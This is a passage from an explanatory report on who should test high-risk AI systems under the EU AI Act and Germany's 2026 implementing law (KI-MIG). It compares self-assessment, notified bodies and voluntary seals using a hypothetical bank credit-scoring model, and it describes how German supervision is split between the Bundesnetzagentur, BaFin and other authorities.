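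Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, so the testing industry helped write the paper. Most of the others work at universities or the Weizenbaum Institute, and the paper's call for public participation goes well beyond what a testing company needs to sell audits.

### The TÜV-Verband's demand and its members' fees

The TÜV-Verband wants a simpler rule that would require a notified body to check every high-risk system before sale. In 2022, it proposed removing the self-assessment option for biometric systems that follow harmonised standards. It relied heavily on the precedent of EU product law, which requires outside tests for lifts and many medical devices.

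The comparison with safety inspections of equipment such as lifts works best for AI that can physically injure someone. Engineers agree on how to test a lift's brakes, but there is less agreement on how to test whether a recruitment tool is fair. The TÜV-Verband itself conceded that lawmakers and standards bodies had more work to do before testers could turn ethical principles into practical methods.

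The TÜV-Verband's *Empfehlungen zu den AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023), published in July during the final negotiations on the AI Act, argued that notified bodies would generally need full access to the necessary data, such as source code and training data. It proposed that certificates be valid for four years, because AI systems change quickly, and that the EU consider financial support to reduce the burden on small firms and start-ups. The association also opposed a plan to let providers opt out of the high-risk category by notifying an authority, because it expected some to use this to avoid the rules.

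The TÜV-Verband took a similar line on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. The European Parliament wanted providers to assess their own models, arguing that testing bodies lacked the expertise. The association replied that nobody yet had comprehensive tools for testing these models, so self-assessment had the same problem. It proposed that notified bodies test any models lawmakers considered highly critical, after a transition period to develop the methods. In September 2026, it called for independent tests of the most powerful models before release.

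The TÜV companies would earn money from a wider duty to test, which would bring them clients that can now assess their own systems, in addition to those that buy voluntary certificates. The TÜV-Verband argued in 2022 that a notified body has no conflict of interest over the result because it neither makes nor uses the system. It also pointed to the accreditation and continuing state supervision of notified bodies.

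If the provider pays for the test whatever the outcome, the tester does not need the system to pass, which answers part of the objection. But most providers can choose their notified body, so a strict tester could lose clients to a lenient one. The TÜV-Verband wanted uniform rules for designating notified bodies across the EU, which would make it harder for testers to compete by being lenient. Its members would still have an interest in having more systems to test.

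The vzbv and AlgorithmWatch also distrust self-assessment, and neither sells conformity assessments, so the case for outside checks does not depend on the TÜV companies' motives. But they do not support everything the TÜV-Verband wants. AlgorithmWatch was open to public scrutiny in place of hired auditors, and in 2022 the vzbv would have let providers that met all the standards choose whether to use an outside auditor.

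The state could also do more of the checking itself. Martini proposed a federal unit of technical experts, similar to the Federal Office for Information Security, to help the existing authorities examine complex software. Its staff would not depend on the companies they examined for business, although he thought a private company might recruit specialists more easily.

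## Where the two sides disagree, and the evidence on each point

Suppose a bank's developers build a model that estimates how likely each loan applicant is to default. They train it on past loans, using data such as income, existing debts and payment history. A short payment history raises the model's estimate, so it overestimates the risk of lending to people who moved to Germany recently, and many who would repay a loan do not get one. Who checks the model may affect whether anyone notices this before launch.

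| Proposal, law or standard | Who would check the bank's model |
|---|---|
| White paper by Heesen and colleagues (2020) | A public authority if the bank has great market power, otherwise probably an accredited certifier |
| vzbv proposal (2022) | The bank, if the model meets all relevant harmonised standards and the bank does not want an outside test; otherwise an external body |
| TÜV-Verband's demand | A notified body in every case |
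| AI Act | The bank |
| MISSION KI standard | The bank, voluntarily, although the standard covers only systems below the high-risk threshold |

The bank built the model itself, so it is the provider under the AI Act. If it had bought the model, the software company would be the provider and would do the self-assessment.

The positions in the table are much closer for a chatbot that tells customers when the bank's branches open. Nobody would require an independent test of it, though the bank could buy a certificate. The two sides disagree mainly about high-risk systems that providers may assess themselves, such as those for credit, recruitment and education.

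### Is self-assessment reliable?

The bank has some advantages over an outside tester. It knows its customers and its data, and it can test the model throughout development. The AI Act sets the requirements, so the bank cannot invent its own, and supervisors can examine its records later.

*Welche Zertifizierung ist hilfreich für Verbraucher\*innen?* (Baeva, Brunner and colleagues, 2023), a white paper on what certificates do for consumers, lists what can still go wrong. A provider can set the pass mark too low, choose convenient criteria, test too little or leave gaps in its monitoring after launch. The bank might compare men with women but never compare recent immigrants with other applicants. The model would then go into use with that fault even if the bank's paperwork were complete and accurate. An outside tester could leave out the same comparison, but has less reason to.

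The list came from a series of workshops and does not measure how often these things happen. Some of the twelve authors also had a professional interest in standards and tests. Two worked for DIN, the German standards institute, and Maximilian Poretschkin had co-written the KI-Prüfkatalog.

Kutz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed eight experts from manufacturing, education, consulting firms and trade associations for a 2023 Fraunhofer white paper, *KI-Zertifizierung und Absicherung im Kontext des EU AI Act*. The experts disagreed about the benefits of certification, but their requirements included a way to ensure that self-assessments follow all the rules and metrics for judging when a provider has dealt with a risk well enough. Kutz and colleagues concluded from the interviews that most companies were not sufficiently prepared for the AI Act.

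Eight interviews are too few to show how common these problems were, and companies have had three years to prepare since then. The lack of metrics is also a problem for outside testers, who need to know what counts as a pass as much as the bank does.

Kutz and colleagues also charted cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI. Nearly half of the cases were connected with ethnicity or gender, which supports the worry about discrimination. But the charts do not separate systems tested by outsiders from those tested only by their makers, so they cannot show which kind of testing works better.

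The evidence is stronger on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors, although it comes from pollution control. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a two-year field experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally hired their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their emissions.

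Smoke is easier to measure than fairness, and German testers work under state supervision, so the size of the effect could be very different for AI. Still, the experiment weakens the TÜV-Verband's argument that notified bodies have no conflict of interest. It weakens the case for voluntary certification at least as much, because the provider chooses the tester and may be able to keep a failed test secret. A mandatory audit would be more convincing if an authority assigned the tester, but the AI Act lets most providers choose their own.

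Once the high-risk duties apply, German supervisors could produce better evidence by retesting a random sample of self-assessed systems to learn how often providers had missed a serious fault.

### Do voluntary seals inform consumers?

Baeva and colleagues thought voluntary certificates could help people judge AI products, provided independent bodies did the testing and published their criteria. They recommended a simple message for most buyers and more detail for experts and consumer organisations. They also suggested that accredited certifiers could share one programme, perhaps with a legally protected label, so that the label would always mean the same thing.

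Baeva and colleagues based their warning on the market for sustainable goods. They cited Gossen and colleagues (2022), who studied sustainability labels for fashion in German online shops. Only 14 percent of the products labelled as sustainable had a credible seal based on third-party tests, while two thirds had a label that the manufacturer or retailer had defined and awarded itself. Such labels often cover only some aspects of sustainability, and Baeva and colleagues argued that their number leaves shoppers confused and sceptical.

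This is good evidence against seals that anyone can create, but weaker evidence against certification. AI labels could become confusing even if outsiders do all the testing. By 2023, the reinsurer Munich Re was offering an AI seal through its CertAI service, the testing company TÜV IT was issuing certificates, and the consultancy PwC and the testing company DEKRA had announced a joint certifier. Kutz and colleagues noted that each provider of voluntary certificates can choose its own requirements. A buyer comparing two certified products may therefore also have to compare two sets of criteria.

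Buyers also need to know which use the tester examined. Baeva and colleagues gave the example of a smartwatch, which is normally not a high-risk system. If someone uses it to record and analyse data for diagnosing an illness, it may need to meet much stricter requirements. A certificate for counting steps would not show that the watch meets them, but a customer who sees only the logo might not realise this.

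A loan applicant has less use for a certificate than someone buying a smartwatch. Baeva and colleagues asked whether people can refuse the use of AI without being disadvantaged, and whether they can act on the information in a certificate. An applicant could use certificates to choose between two banks if both published what the tester had examined. If only one bank is likely to lend to her, a certificate gives her no real choice, though it might still help her indirectly if the bank fixes the model to get certified. Baeva and colleagues conceded that researchers do not yet know enough about consumers' concerns or how far certificates help people make their own decisions.

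The newest figures are about opinions. For the TÜV-Verband, the polling institute forsa surveyed 1,009 people aged 16 and over in 2026. Hesse reports the main results on testing:

- 73 percent consider voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important.
- 55 percent trust independent testing organisations most to check the safety of AI.
- 6 percent trust the makers most.
- 90 percent think AI carries risks that nobody can currently assess.

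With a sample of this size, random error on the 73 percent is only about three percentage points either way. Interpretation is a bigger problem, because people can call a seal important without ever having looked for one, and their distrust of makers does not show that makers test badly. Worried people also use AI anyway. According to *TÜV-KI-Studie 2026* (2026), 81 percent had tried generative AI, while 92 percent feared that AI would cause a sharp rise in cyberattacks.

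The TÜV-Verband has an interest in the results. It published the 73 percent figure in the press release that announced its members' new certificates. Its earlier survey, which the vzbv cited in 2021, had found strong support for independent tests before launch. The two results do not conflict, since people can want compulsory tests for some systems and voluntary certificates for others. But they give little help in deciding which systems belong in which group.

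An experiment would give better evidence on whether seals work. Researchers could show shoppers similar AI products with and without a certificate, record which they choose, and then ask what they think the tester checked.

### Are there enough testers and standards?

Companies worry that compulsory testing will delay even sound products. The electrical industry association ZVEI has warned of a bottleneck at the testing bodies. The experts whom Kutz and colleagues interviewed made the same point and wanted testers to demand no more than was technically necessary. They also asked for help for start-ups and smaller firms, clear rules on how long a certificate lasts, and a list of changes that a company can make without losing it. For example, a bank that updates its scoring model every few months would need to know whether each update means waiting for another test.

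The KI-Bundesverband, the AI companies' association, is also concerned about delays. In its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026), a comment on the draft of the German implementing law (KI-MIG), it praised a rule that lets a company treat a trial of a high-risk system in real conditions as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days. The final law contains this rule, but the rule applies only to trials and puts no time limit on a notified body's assessment.

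The testing companies think the state's own procedures could become a bottleneck. In July 2026, the TÜV-Verband called for authorities to quickly build the capacity to supervise the market and designate testers, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026). A month earlier, the association had asked the EU to include accreditation in its revision of the general framework for product law, in *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt* (2026).

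The KI-MIG, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), sets out how companies become authorised to test biometric systems. The accreditation body DAkkS assesses the company. If the company meets the AI Act's requirements, the Federal Office for Information Security authorises it, a role the office holds until Germany names the authority responsible under a separate EU law on cybersecurity. The office also notifies the European Commission and the other EU countries, and the authorisation takes effect only if none of them objects. For AI in regulated products, testers deal with the authorities that already designate them under product law.

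Germany set up this procedure late. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but the KI-MIG came into force almost a year later. German testers therefore had little time to become notified bodies before August 2026, when the high-risk duties were originally due to start.

The number of testers Germany needs depends on which rule applies. Suppose providers want to launch 400 Annex III systems in one year, 32 of them biometric, and one team of testers can assess eight systems a year (all invented figures). Germany would need at most four teams under the AI Act, because only the biometric systems could require outside testing, and 50 under the TÜV-Verband's rule, which would cover all 400.

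Under the vzbv's 2022 proposal, the number of testing teams needed would depend on the harmonised standards. If the standards were complete and every provider followed them, no teams would be strictly necessary, although some providers would still want an outside test. If there were no standards, every system would need an outside test, and the country would again need 50 teams. Delays to the standards would therefore increase the demand for tests while leaving testers with fewer standards to test against.

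Standards matter because the AI Act's requirements are general. For example, the Act requires good data and risk management, but Kutz and colleagues found that it did not specify how good the data must be or how a company should prove it. They counted on standards to fill these gaps and expected most to be ready in 2025. The German standardisation roadmap of 2022 had listed 116 areas that needed standards, some specific to one industry.

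In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, largely because the European standards bodies had not finished the standards on time and other technical guidance was also late. The delay is a problem for both sides, because without standards the bank has to work out for itself how to show that its model is fair, and a TÜV tester would have to work out how to check the bank's evidence.

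A shortage of testers is a good reason to phase in compulsory tests or begin with the most critical systems, but a weaker reason to rule out compulsory tests permanently. Testing companies are unlikely to hire many AI specialists until they expect enough work. The European Commission has the power to extend the notified-body procedure to Annex III uses, and could do so one group at a time.

### The EU postponement and the German implementing law

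The EU amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for credit scoring and the other Annex III uses by 16 months, to December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Other parts of the Act still took effect at the beginning of August 2026, as Bergt (2026) reported in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*.

The amendment changed some assessment procedures for products, but a bank may still assess its own credit-scoring model. Supporters of mandatory audits therefore made no progress on their main demand. Critics of the AI Act were also dissatisfied. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and called the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU had mainly given itself more time.

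Germany's KI-MIG (roughly, the AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act) took effect on 29 July 2026. The cabinet adopted the draft on 11 February 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's analysis, *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Bundestag passed the law in June. The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, approved it in July after a call for the mediation committee failed, Pappelbaum (2026) reported in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*.

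The law makes the Bundesnetzagentur the main supervisor of the AI Act in Germany. In its announcement, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) named staff management, critical infrastructure and education among the areas it supervises. It also coordinates the other authorities and receives complaints. To help companies comply, it offers an online tool for estimating a system's risk. It is also setting up a regulatory sandbox where smaller firms in particular can develop and test AI under supervision.

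Several other authorities share the work:

- The financial supervisor BaFin is responsible for AI that banks, insurers and other firms it supervises use in their regulated financial business.
- Existing product authorities supervise AI in the products they already cover.
- The federal states supervise AI used by their own public bodies, such as state police forces.
- An independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur supervises most other high-risk AI in law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes. Its three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents, and it has to report to the Bundestag every year.

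BaFin would therefore supervise the bank's scoring model. If an online shop used a similar model to decide which customers may pay in instalments, the Bundesnetzagentur would probably supervise it.

This arrangement has been less controversial than compulsory tests. The digital industry association Bitkom called the Bundesnetzagentur's central role pragmatic, although it wanted lean structures and efficient procedures. The KI-Bundesverband welcomed the planned chamber, and the TÜV-Verband welcomed the concentration of supervision in one agency.

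A rejected loan applicant can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which must provide an accessible and easy-to-use complaints system. The agency passes the complaint to BaFin and tells the applicant it has done so. This partly meets the vzbv's 2025 call for a simple portal. The law requires the agency's coordination centre to consult civil society, trade unions, business and researchers regularly, but the provision on the centre does not create the independent advisory board the vzbv had asked for.

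BaFin can then investigate. The KI-MIG allows supervisors to examine systems remotely, for example through a programming interface, and to bring in outside experts for technical work. BaFin could perhaps send the bank's model invented applications that differ only in the length of the payment history, much as the vzbv suggested in 2019. Private testers such as the TÜV companies might assist, but BaFin would make the decisions. This division of roles resembles one of the two legal forms Martini described.

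If the bank fails to give the applicant an explanation that the AI Act requires, BaFin can fine it up to 50,000 euros. The same limit applies if a company withholds required documents from the authorities or does not carry out a compulsory assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights. The AI Act itself sets much higher fines for more serious breaches. German authorities cannot fine public bodies for breaking either set of rules.
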